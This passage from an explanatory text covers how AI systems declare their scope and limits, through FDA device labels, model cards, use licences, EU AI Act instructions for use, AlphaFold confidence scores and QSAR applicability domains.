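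IDx-DR still has better public evidence than most AI devices. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed FDA's public summaries for 130 devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, the only studies reported were retrospective, meaning they ran the device on data collected earlier. The summaries for 93 devices reported no evaluation at more than one site, and only 17 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% of the approvals reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 81.6% did not report their age.

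These reviews cover only what FDA and the makers published. FDA's reviewers may have seen more, so a missing figure does not prove that a maker skipped the test. But a hospital has only the public record to judge whether a device suits its own patients, and for most devices that record doesn't contain enough information.

### What FDA wants on the label

FDA proposed a remedy in January 2025. In FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance document, the agency lists what the label of an AI device should disclose. Much of the list bears directly on the operating envelope:

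- the inputs the model needs, including compatible equipment and the right way to acquire images
- what the output means, how to use it and how far the device automates the task
- where the training and test data came from, with the study sites, sample sizes and method of deciding the right answer
- the demographic make-up of the training data
- performance with confidence intervals, and across groups of patients, sites and types of equipment
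- all known limitations, even those too minor for a formal warning.

As an example of a limitation, FDA describes a model whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. If the model suggests that form as a diagnosis, the user would benefit from knowing how few cases it was trained on. The agency also asks makers to define ambiguous terms. For instance, a hospital and a maker may both have a data field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report.

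With such a label, a clinic whose patients are mostly Asian could see that a trial had included 12 Asian participants. The clinic would still have to decide whether to use the device.

The guidance still appears to be a draft, and it would not be binding even in final form. FDA put the final version on the lower-priority list for its 2026 fiscal year. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, head of the agency's device centre, said the centre still planned to issue it, MedTech Dive reported. AI guidance is again among the priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

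### Changing the model while the statement stays the same

The FDA has traditionally assessed a device at one point in time and required a new submission for significant changes. This works better for a hip implant than for a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. Since 2022, US law has allowed a maker to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make.

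FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, finalised in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely effects. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the listed changes without asking FDA again, but the device has to stay within its intended use.

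Suppose the plan for a retinal screening tool allows its maker to retrain the model on new photographs from the same camera. The plan might require each new version to match the old one's sensitivity and specificity on a fixed group of test patients before it goes out to clinics. The maker would need a new submission to add glaucoma detection, because that would give the tool another purpose.

IDx had a simpler arrangement in 2018, a protocol that specified how large a software change would require a new 510(k) submission. By 2021 the company had a new version with an updated interface. It supported the interface with a usability study and relied on the original trial for clinical data, according to the clearance record at Innolitics. FDA later cleared version 2.3 with indications worded almost exactly as they were in 2018.

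Stable wording means clinics don't have to relearn the rules with every update. But a retrained model can improve for most patients and get worse for a few, so its competence region may change while the indications stay the same. How well a plan guards against this depends on its tests. If the fixed test group contains only three Asian patients with the disease, the tests will probably miss a drop in accuracy for Asian patients.

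### Off-label use

A clinician uses a device off-label when the use falls outside its authorised indications. American doctors may generally do this. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act expressly does not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient for any condition.

The maker has much less freedom. If Digital Diagnostics advertised its system for 15-year-olds, FDA could treat the advertisement as evidence of a new, unauthorised intended use and take action against the company. A maker may answer a doctor's unprompted question about such a use. It may also share certain scientific publications with clinicians, under conditions that FDA set out in separate guidance in January 2025.

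There are good reasons to leave doctors this freedom. Trials exclude many people who need care, and a maker may never pay for another trial just to add a small group to the label. For example, the system has no trial data for a 20-year-old with type 1 diabetes, but if that patient lives hours from the nearest eye specialist, the alternative may be no examination. The 2024 trial paper cites insurance data in which only 15.3% of people with diabetes had regular eye examinations. A doctor who knows the patient can weigh the missing trial data against the risk of no examination better than the people who wrote the label.

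This argument depends on the doctor being able to judge the result, and an autonomous device removes much of that ability. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label can watch for side effects and stop the treatment. IDx-DR is meant for clinics where nobody is trained to read a retina, so the staff are unlikely to notice if it misses disease in a patient outside its indications. The patient goes home reassured and may not learn of the error until their sight gets worse.

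The indications therefore restrict what the maker can claim far more than what a clinic can do. Doctors may depart from the label, but they cannot bypass the image-quality check, because the software withholds the result if the image fails. The limits on age and earlier diagnosis hold only if the clinic follows them, or if someone adds a software check that requires both details before accepting a photograph.

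## Declaring out-of-scope uses in model documentation

Regulators review a medical device's label before the maker may sell the device. Most trained models that are not medical devices reach users without such a review, and often the only statement of their operating envelope is what the publisher chose to write. Publishers usually write this in a model card, a short document that accompanies the model.

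Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the format, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. Their card has nine sections on one or two pages. The section on intended use has three entries:

- primary intended uses, such as recognising plants worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest
- primary intended users, such as hobbyists or companies
- out-of-scope uses, meaning related tasks that people might try, or other technology they might confuse with the model.

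The last entry was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. One of the paper's examples rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another limits a classifier to black-and-white images and directs users with colour images to a different model. Software could check either limit before running the model.

The paper's two complete cards are less exact. The card for a smile detector rules out detecting emotions because annotators labelled how faces looked, not what people felt. The card for a classifier of toxic comments rules out fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals, but gives no reasons. A reader can't tell whether the classifier is bad at judgements about individuals or whether its developers think it would be wrong to make them.

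When the smile detector labelled someone as smiling, it was also wrong more often for older men than for anyone else. This result appears in a chart, but the card doesn't list photographs of older men as out of scope, so readers have to work out that limit themselves.

### Hugging Face's template

Hugging Face runs the largest public site for sharing trained models. It hosted more than 2.6 million models in February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Each model's page displays its card, if it has one. The company's *LLM Course documentation* recommends cards but does not require them.

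Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides uses into direct use of the model as it comes, downstream use after further training or inside a larger application, and out-of-scope use. Under out-of-scope use, publishers list ways in which the model "will not work" and what users "ought not do" with it. The template has no instruction to distinguish the two. Hugging Face's course page *Building a model card* also puts out-of-scope areas and areas of poor performance under the same heading.

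The template recommends that an expert on technology and society write the out-of-scope entry and that the developer write the section on limitations. The person who knows where the model failed its tests may therefore not be the one who lists the uses to avoid.

### Inaccurate, untested and forbidden uses

Suppose a botanist publishes a plant recogniser for the Pacific Northwest with the warning "Not suitable for high-stakes use. Performance may vary." Users can't tell from this warning whether a particular photograph or planned use is out of scope. The table shows a usable version, with invented figures.

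| Ground | Declaration | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | Do not use on seedlings. The model named 41% of 400 seedlings correctly, compared with 93% of 2,000 plants in flower. | Wait until the plant flowers |
| Too inaccurate for the purpose | Do not use to decide whether a plant is safe to eat. About one flowering plant in 14 gets the wrong name. | Ask an expert |
| Untested | We have not tested plants growing outside Oregon, Washington and British Columbia. | Test the model on local plants whose names are known |
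| Forbidden | Do not use to find protected orchids for collecting. | Nothing that would make the use acceptable |

An accuracy of 93% is good enough for a curious walker but not for someone gathering food where deadly water hemlock grows. A warning about accuracy therefore has to specify the purpose as well as the kind of photograph. The ban on using the model to collect orchids doesn't depend on accuracy, and a more accurate model would help collectors do more damage.

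Warnings about accuracy also go out of date. Version 1 of the toxicity classifier performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but Mitchell and colleagues report more even results for version 5. A warning about those words would have needed to specify the version, but a ban on using the classifier to judge individuals could stay the same.

If a card mixes these grounds, users may draw the wrong lesson from their own tests. Someone who finds that the plant recogniser works well in Idaho, where the botanist never tested it, might decide that the whole list is too strict and also ignore the ban on collecting.

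Untested uses are the hardest to list because they are endless. The publisher can instead describe the conditions it tested and treat everything else as untested, much as a restrictive operational design domain (ODD) excludes every condition it doesn't mention.

### What publishers write

The largest early study of model cards describes Hugging Face as it was in October 2022. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each publisher had filled in:

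| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

They also sorted the sentences in each section by topic. Of the completed sections on uses, 58.2% described what the model was for, but only 8.1% mentioned misapplications such as malicious or high-stakes use.

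Some of the text that keyword searches find is filler, because certain software tools create cards automatically and leave phrases such as "More information needed" under the headings. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues removed this filler before examining 456,545 models that were ready for use in June 2024. Only 2.2% documented risks or limitations, and 15.9% reported any evaluation. These percentages include models with no card, but even among models with cards, the researchers found a much lower rate than Liang and colleagues did.

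Chakraborti and colleagues then looked at 789 language models from a public leaderboard. With factors such as model size and team size held constant, the odds that a model's card documented risks fell by 53% for each standard deviation increase in the model's score. Users who choose a model by its rank may therefore get less information about where it fails.

More recent studies disagree about how much has changed. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 cards from Hugging Face and found that roughly 60% addressed out-of-scope use. That figure includes superficial mentions, and 100 cards are a small sample of the site's total. The cards gave usage information under 97 different section names, so a hurried reader could easily miss it.

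In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool to convert the documentation of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into standard machine-readable records. Every record contained the basic identifying fields, but the fields drawn from model cards, including limitations and ethical considerations, were on average 19.5% complete. Because headings vary so much, the tool may have missed some text that a person would have found, but other software that relies on such records would miss it too.

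Language models can now draft out-of-scope statements. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes a prompt for listing uses the model is not designed for, likely misuses and more suitable alternatives. The prompt does not cover conditions the developers never tested. A language model can guess plausible misuses from the kind of model it is describing, but it can identify untested conditions only if somebody wrote them down.

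### Do users read or obey the declarations?

The best experiment on the effect of model cards measured downloads. In November 2022 Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. A team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote the cards, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Downloads of the 42 models rose moderately by comparison.

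This suggests that documentation helps people choose a model, but not that they keep to its declared uses. A download counts the same whether or not the user follows the out-of-scope list. Many downloads are also made by software that fetches a model each time it needs one, without anyone opening the model's page. Wu and colleagues found that popular models have longer cards, but this could be because well-funded teams produce both better models and better documentation.

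Researchers know more about the people who write model cards than about whether out-of-scope declarations change what users do. Liang and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study which found that the sections on uses and limitations were the hardest to write. To find out whether declarations change behaviour, researchers would have to give similar users the same model with and without an out-of-scope list and record how they used it.

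### Licences that restrict use

A model card is not legally binding by itself, so a publisher who wants to forbid a use can put the ban in the model's licence, the legal terms for copying and running it. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) generally let people use and modify a model but list prohibited uses, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 under such a licence, which prohibits using it to give medical advice.

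These licences are hard to enforce. The publisher has to discover the breach, which is difficult when someone runs the model on a private computer, and then be willing to go to court. Someone harmed by the misuse usually isn't a party to the licence and may be unable to enforce it. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If it doesn't, a publisher may have little claim against someone who obtained the weights without agreeing to the terms.

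Restrictions on use also conflict with the standard definition of open-source software, which forbids discrimination against any field of activity. Many publishers don't choose a licence. The tool that Erfan and colleagues used found no licence for about 27% of the models.

Even a strong licence is a poor way to describe where a model works. It can ban medical advice, but a botanist won't learn from it whether the model works on seedlings. Hugging Face asks publishers to link to the licence rather than put its terms in the section on uses, so someone who reads only that section can miss a binding ban.

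### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes declarations mandatory for high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems for recruitment and education. The provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the law's current text. The instructions must include:

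- the intended purpose
- the level of accuracy that the provider tested for and that users can expect
- known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy
- foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

When appropriate, the provider must also report performance for particular groups of people and specify the input data. The list covers inaccurate uses well but doesn't expressly require the provider to name untested conditions, so a reader may have to infer them from what the provider discloses about its tests.

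According to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, misuse is foreseeable if it departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A provider therefore has to consider how people will use the system as well as how they are meant to use it.

The Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use these systems in their work. Article 26 requires them to take measures to ensure they follow the instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk becomes its provider.

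Suppose an employer takes a toxicity classifier sold for comment moderation, runs job applicants' old forum posts through it, and rejects everyone with a high score. The employer has given the classifier a new, high-risk purpose and would take on the provider's duties, including testing the system for recruitment and writing instructions for that use.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from the original general date of 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products that EU safety law already covers. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the new dates cover all the requirements in the first three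 sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, including Articles 13, 25 and 26.

Many public model cards will remain outside these rules even then. Chakraborti and colleagues note that European lawmakers largely exempted open-source AI from strict reporting requirements. But an employer who builds a recruitment system from a free model can't rely on that exemption.

### Does documentation only move responsibility?

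Publishers have an incentive to list many out-of-scope uses, because a warning costs far less than a test or a repair and they can point to it after an accident. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes that model cards include a statement of scope to exclude known problems that the producer can't or doesn't intend to fix. Its example is a language model with no protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that the model processes. The statement would warn people who adopt the model but leave them to deal with the attacks.

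The AI Act can have a similar effect. If someone else turns a company's system into a high-risk one, the company must normally give the new provider information and technical access. Under Article 25(2) as originally published, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* reproduces, this duty does not apply if the company had clearly specified that nobody may make such a change. The employer in the example would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to the documents needed to fulfil them.

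Nobody can identify misuse without a declared use to compare it with. If a rejected job applicant learns that an employer used a classifier, they can point out that its model card rules out judgements about individuals, and a regulator can ask the employer why it ignored the card. Mitchell and colleagues expected people affected by a model to use cards this way to pursue remedies.

That reply is convincing only when the declaration is specific. An employer can argue that first-round screening isn't "high-stakes", but can hardly deny that rejecting an applicant is a judgement about an individual. A vague declaration still protects the publisher, so the objection is fair for most of the cards the studies describe.

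A declaration should also excuse the publisher less when the publisher could have done more to prevent the misuse. A company that has released a model's weights can't take them back, so a clear warning may be most of what it can still offer. But a company that runs the model on its own servers can close the account of a recruitment firm that misuses it. Its model card is a poor defence if it knows about the misuse and keeps serving the firm.

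## Usage guidance for protein structure predictors

The botanist's model card gives the same warnings for every photograph. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, comes with general warnings too, but it also attaches scores to every prediction. Users need both the warnings and the scores to work out which parts of a prediction they can rely on, and for what.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, which the company built with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), holds more than 200 million predictions. The latest version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules. People can use AlphaFold 3 through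 the AlphaFold Server website or run it themselves with the code and parameters, which Google DeepMind released in November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024).

### Suitable and unsuitable questions

AlphaFold 2 works best on natural proteins with many known relatives. It compares related sequences, because amino acids that change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein. According to teaching notes from the University of Virginia, AlphaFold 2 is "unreliable for intrinsically disordered proteins", which have no fixed shape, and "not validated for mutational analysis". It may also do badly on synthetic proteins and on proteins unlike any in the databases.

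Users can easily overlook the exclusion of mutations, because they can enter a mutated sequence and still get a structure back. Skoltech's *AlphaFault* describes a PLOS One study in which AlphaFold failed to compare the stability of very similar structures. For questions about mutations, EMBL-EBI offers scores from a separate model, AlphaMissense, which has an "ambiguous" class for mutations it can't classify precisely enough.

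AlphaFold 3 removed some exclusions and brought new ones, which EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* describes.

| Subject | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Proteins, alone or with other proteins | Also DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules |
| Movement | One static structure | Still one static structure |
| Proteins with no close relatives | May be inaccurate | Still difficult |
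| Disordered regions | Ribbon-like loops with low scores | Occasionally false helices, usually with very low scores |
| Small molecules | Not included | Wrong handedness in 4.4% of cases on one benchmark |
| Mutations | Not validated | Not mentioned |

The static structure may also be the wrong one. The protein cereblon is open when it is alone and closes when it binds certain small molecules, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases.

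For the last row of the table, users can't tell from EMBL-EBI's list whether AlphaFold 3 handles mutations better or the list simply omits them.

EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Server* lists further limits of the website. A job can contain at most 5,000 tokens, where a token is one amino acid, one unit of DNA or RNA, or one atom of a small molecule. Users must choose small molecules from a fixed list, and the output never includes water or hydrogen atoms. The Server also does not model the cell membrane in which many proteins sit, though some users report that adding 50 to 100 fatty acid molecules makes up for this.

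Software can check the size of a job or the name of a molecule, but not why someone wants the structure, so users have to apply the exclusions that concern their question themselves.

### The score for each amino acid

The predicted local distance difference test (pLDDT) gives each amino acid, or residue, in the chain a score from 0 to 100. It estimates the result of a test that requires the real structure. The test measures the distances from a residue to its neighbours, which are those within 15 ångströms according to UCSF RBVI's *AlphaFold Error Estimates*. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) If f(d) is the share of these distances that the prediction gets right to within d ångströms, then

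score = 100 × [f(0.5) + f(1) + f(2) + f(4)] / 4

A residue with 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% of its distances correct to within the four tolerances therefore scores 82.5. Nobody can run this test on a protein whose structure is unknown, so AlphaFold predicts the score along with the structure.

EMBL-EBI's training page *pLDDT* divides the scores into four bands. In the table, "backbone" means the protein chain itself, and "side chains" means the groups of atoms that stick out from it.

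| pLDDT | Label | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Very high | The backbone and side chains are usually accurate |
| 70 to 90 | Confident | The backbone is usually right, but some side chains are in the wrong place |
| 50 to 70 | Low | No separate advice |
| Below 50 | Very low | The region may have no fixed shape, or AlphaFold may lack the information to predict it |

Users should apply the bands to each part of a protein, not to its average. The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database page *Insulin gene enhancer protein ISL-1*, for example, lists an average of 71.92 across the human protein's 349 residues. A protein could reach roughly that average with 60% of its residues at 93 and the rest at 40, so a user who relied on the average would trust predictions of almost no value for many residues.

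A high confidence score can also be misleading. AlphaFold 2 assigns high confidence to a helix in the protein 4E-BP2 that forms only when the protein binds a partner. EMBL-EBI notes that the bound structure was in the training data.

### The error between two parts

Many proteins have two or more domains, which are compact parts often joined by flexible linkers. pLDDT covers only nearby residues, so it can't show whether the domains are correctly placed relative to each other, but the predicted aligned error (PAE) can. For residues X and Y, EMBL-EBI's *PAE* defines it as the expected distance between the predicted and real positions of X when the two structures are aligned at Y.

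The database shows these errors as a square grid, with the chain along both axes. Dark green means a small error and pale green a large one, up to a cut-off of 31 Å. A dark diagonal always appears because each residue is aligned with itself, and users can ignore it. A dark square on the diagonal usually marks a domain. If the area linking two such squares is also dark, the relative position of the domains is probably right. UCSF RBVI's rule of thumb is a PAE below 5 Å. The error at residue X when aligned on residue Y can differ from the error at Y when aligned on X, so users should check both halves of the grid.

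A predicted structure can look convincing even when the expected error in the relative positions of its domains is large. In the predicted structure of MDC1, a protein involved in responding to DNA damage, two domains appear close together, but EMBL-EBI warns that their relative positions are "essentially random".

### A protein with two good domains

AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of a hypothetical protein of 600 residues. Domain A covers residues 1 to 300 and has an average pLDDT of 94. The next 20 residues form a linker with a pLDDT of 45, and the rest form domain B, with a pLDDT of 92. The PAE is about 3 Å within each domain but 25 Å between them. In the predicted structure, the domains touch and form a groove that looks like a good place for a drug to bind.

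These scores are consistent because most residues in domain A have no neighbours in domain B within 15 Å, so moving domain B would hardly change their pLDDT. But a domain of this size is roughly 40 Å across, and an error of 25 Å is more than half its width.

| Question | Can the user rely on the prediction? |
|---|---|
| Which known proteins does domain A resemble? | Yes, because its backbone is probably right |
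| Which side chains line a pocket inside domain B? | Probably, as a starting point for an experiment |
| Does a drug fit the groove between the domains? | No, because the groove may not exist |
| How far apart are residues 200 and 500? | No, because they are in different domains |
| What shape is the linker? | No, and it may have no fixed shape |
| Would a mutation at residue 150 unfold domain A? | No, whatever the score |

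The protein's average pLDDT is 91.4, so a program that kept every protein with an average above 90 would accept it and pass the false groove to the next stage of a drug search. The program would also need to check the PAE.

The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database has an example of the same point in a real human protein, encoded by the gene GNE. The protein's error grid has two dark squares, one for each domain, and high error everywhere between the domains.

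### Accuracy and permission

Some limits on the use of AlphaFold come from its licence, not its accuracy. DeepMind first released the parameters of AlphaFold 2 for non-commercial use only, then changed the licence to allow commercial use.

AlphaFold 3 can make more kinds of prediction than AlphaFold 2, but fewer people are allowed to use it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the request form for the model's parameters, bars commercial organisations and anyone doing research for them. It also forbids using the output to train similar models. A drug company may use a prediction from the AlphaFold database, which is licensed for academic and commercial use, but not an AlphaFold 3 prediction of the same protein, however high its confidence scores.

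Permission can depend on how someone runs the model. EMBL-EBI tells users of AlphaFold Server not to put the server's output into docking tools, which fit candidate drugs into a protein. The request form doesn't include this ban among its main terms. The form also lists a non-commercial licence for the code, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the notes that accompany the code, lists Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. A company could therefore adapt the code but would have to train its own parameters.

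Clinical use is subject to both kinds of limit. According to the database's notice, its predictions "have not been validated for, and are not approved for, any clinical use". This describes a lack of evidence and approval, but doesn't forbid clinical use outright. Google DeepMind goes further with AlphaFold 3 and tells users not to use the model or its output for clinical purposes. A hospital could respond to the first notice by running a validation study and seeking approval, but for AlphaFold 3 it would also need Google's permission.

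Google can enforce its terms to some extent. It gives the parameters only to people who apply, puts a unique identifier in each applicant's file, and keeps records to investigate violations. It has no similar way to enforce the limits on accuracy. In the notes, Google DeepMind makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using the model.

### Do databases and researchers follow the guidance?

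Institutions that share AlphaFold 3 or its output often pass on the legal terms too. Boston University tells people who want to run the model on its computing cluster to read the terms. CAMEO, a service that evaluates structure predictors, states in its *Terms and Conditions* that the terms cover AlphaFold 3 models. HANSEN, a Cambridge leprosy database, requires the legal notice to stay with any AlphaFold 3 output it displays or exports. AlphaFold Server includes a copy of the terms in every download, according to EMBL-EBI's *Interpreting results from AlphaFold Server*.

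The accuracy scores don't always stay with the structure. AlphaFold 2 saves pLDDT in the same file as the atoms' positions, but it saves PAE in a separate file, according to EMBL-EBI. If a biologist emails only the structure of the two-domain protein to a colleague, the colleague can see that both domains score above 90 but not that their arrangement is uncertain.

The pLDDT score in an AlphaFold structure file is easy to misread. AlphaFold stores it in the B-factor field, which in experimental structures usually shows how much an atom's position varies. A high pLDDT means more certainty, whereas a high B-factor normally means less. UCSF ChimeraX, a structure viewer, avoids the confusion by automatically colouring AlphaFold predictions by pLDDT. Its colours differ from those in the AlphaFold database, so users still need to check the key.

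Labels also have to distinguish predictions from experiments. The database's identifiers begin with AF, as in AF-P61371-F1, while experimental structures have short codes such as 4JCJ. In October 2026 the database began adding notes from published papers on individual residues, using links that experimental structures support. A user can now see a well-supported note about a residue's function where the residue's position is poorly predicted.

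These practices make the guidance available, but there is much less evidence on whether biologists follow it. Researchers could find out by collecting papers that draw conclusions from the arrangement of domains in AlphaFold predictions, then checking how many of those arrangements had a low PAE.

### Applying the envelope to each prediction

Scores for each part of a prediction let users keep the good parts. In the example, users would have lost two accurate domains under a general rule against proteins with two domains, and would have accepted the false groove under a rule allowing them. Even without knowing what was in the training data, users can see that AlphaFold rates one region as much less reliable than another.

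In return, they have to know which score answers their question. Two more scores cover the structure as a whole (pTM) and the contacts between molecules (ipTM), both from 0 to 1. AlphaFold 3 combines them into a ranking score:

ranking score = 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM + 0.5 × disorder − 100 × clash

Disorder is the share of the structure that appears disordered, and clash is 1 if many atoms overlap and 0 otherwise. In a sample from EMBL-EBI's course, ipTM and pTM are both 0.91, disorder is 0.18 and clash is 0, which gives a ranking score of 1.0. The score can go as high as 1.5, so 1.0 does not mean certainty, though a newcomer could read it that way. EMBL-EBI tells people to use the score only to rank predictions against each other.

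The scores also can't show that a question is unsuitable. A mutated sequence may receive scores above 90 even if the mutation would unfold the real protein, so the user has to remember the general exclusion.

IDx-DR, the retinal screening system, withholds a result when the photographs are poor, so its users don't have to judge whether the images were good enough. AlphaFold gives coordinates even for regions with no fixed shape, which leaves users to check the confidence scores. Viewing software could hide residues with a confidence score (pLDDT) below 50 by default, or show two domains separately when the predicted aligned error (PAE) between them is high. This would help keep newcomers from trusting unreliable parts of a prediction, but a biologist looking for disordered regions needs to see the low scores, so the software would have to let experts turn these settings off.

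## Computing a domain of validity from the training data

AlphaFold supplies confidence scores with every prediction, but many QSAR models, which predict properties such as toxicity, return only a number or a label. Their developers therefore have to calculate the applicability domain separately. The OECD made a defined domain one of its five principles for validating QSAR models, but no single method for calculating one is generally accepted. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) describes a free software library that offers 11 methods. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* covers models that predict disruption of thyroid hormones and reports that 32 of them, about 37%, had no explicit domain.

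### Turning a molecule into numbers

Software needs numbers to measure how similar two molecules are. These numbers, called descriptors, each measure one property, such as how many nitrogen atoms a molecule has or how much better it dissolves in fat than in water. With five descriptors, each molecule is a point in a five-dimensional space, and software can calculate the distance between any two points. The developer first has to put the descriptors on a common scale. Otherwise a difference of 50 in molecular weight would count far more than a difference of two nitrogen atoms, even if the nitrogen mattered more.

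A fingerprint is a long row of ones and zeros that records which structural fragments a molecule contains. The common ECFP4 fingerprint describes the surroundings of each atom out to two bonds, usually in 2,048 positions. Chemists compare fingerprints with the Tanimoto similarity:

T = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the numbers of ones in the two fingerprints, and c is the number of ones they share. Identical fingerprints have a similarity of 1. If one molecule has 40 fragments, another has 44 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/54, or 0.56.

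### Ranges and hulls

The simplest domain is a range for each descriptor. A chemical x is inside if, for every descriptor j,

minⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxⱼ

where the limits are the lowest and highest values in the training data. *New public QSAR model for carcinogenicity* prints such a list. In one of its models, for example, the count of a certain type of nitrogen atom runs from 0 to 4, so a chemical with five is outside.

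The developer has to choose which descriptors to check. The method is weak because it checks each descriptor separately. Suppose the training data contain only small molecules that dissolve in water and large ones that dissolve in fat. A large molecule that dissolves in water is within both ranges, although the training data contain nothing like it. Developers can reduce this problem with principal component analysis, which rotates the axes to follow the directions in which the data vary most, but they have to decide how many of the new axes to keep.

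A convex hull fits more tightly. It is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training compounds, like a rubber band around pins on a board. A chemical is inside if it is a weighted average of training compounds:

x = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

The hull needs no cutoff, but the developer still has to choose the descriptors, and each one added makes the hull harder to compute and new compounds more likely to fall outside it. In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) used a collection of compounds that earlier researchers had split at random into 378 for training and 95 for testing. For one model with only five descriptors, 22 of the 95 test compounds fell outside the hull. The hull can also contain large regions with no training compounds, and any chemical in those regions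 still counts as inside the domain.

### Leverage

Leverage measures how far a chemical is from the centre of the training data, allowing for the way the descriptors vary together:

h = x (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵀ

X is the table of training data, with one row per compound and a column of ones for the intercept, and x is the same kind of row for the new chemical. The usual warning limit is three times the average leverage in the training data, or 3p/n, where p is the number of model parameters, including the intercept, and n is the number of training compounds. The multiple of three is a convention that the developer could change, but the software package *QSAR-ME Profiler 2025* still applies it to linear regression models.

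With one descriptor, the formula reduces to

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

A hypothetical model predicts toxicity from log P, the logarithm of how much better a compound dissolves in an oily solvent than in water. Its 20 training compounds have a mean log P of 2.0, and their squared deviations from that mean add up to 38. The model has two parameters, so the warning limit is 3 × 2/20 = 0.30.

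| New compound | Calculation | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| log P of 2.5 | 1/20 + 0.5²/38 | 0.057 | Inside |
| log P of 6 | 1/20 + 4²/38 | 0.47 | Outside |
| log P of 2.5, with an unfamiliar chemical group | 1/20 + 0.5²/38 | 0.057 | Inside, wrongly |

The limit admits any compound with a log P between about −1.1 and 5.1. Suppose the training compounds are all simple alcohols and ketones, and the compound in the last row has an organophosphate group, as some insecticides and nerve agents do. This group can poison the nervous system, but log P doesn't show whether a compound contains it. The model therefore predicts the same toxicity for this compound as for a harmless one with the same log P of 2.5, and both have the same leverage.

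Adding a descriptor that counts phosphorus atoms wouldn't fix this. The count would be zero for all 20 training compounds, so the matrix XᵀX couldn't be inverted, and modelling software usually drops such a column anyway. A range check on the phosphorus count would catch the compound, because its count of 1 is outside the training range of 0 to 0.

Leverage can also mislead when the descriptor is the right one. If ten training compounds have a log P of 0.62 and ten have 3.38, the mean is still 2.0 and the squared deviations still add up to 38. A new compound at 2.0 then gets the lowest possible leverage, 0.05, although the nearest training compound is 1.38 away. This makes sense in a linear regression, because the fitted line is most certain in the middle of the data, but the low leverage is useful only if toxicity follows a straight line across the gap.

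### Neighbours and density

To avoid trusting the centre of the data too much, a developer can measure how far a chemical is from the training compounds closest to it. The average distance to the k nearest neighbours is

dₖ(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, xᵢ), summed over the k closest training compounds

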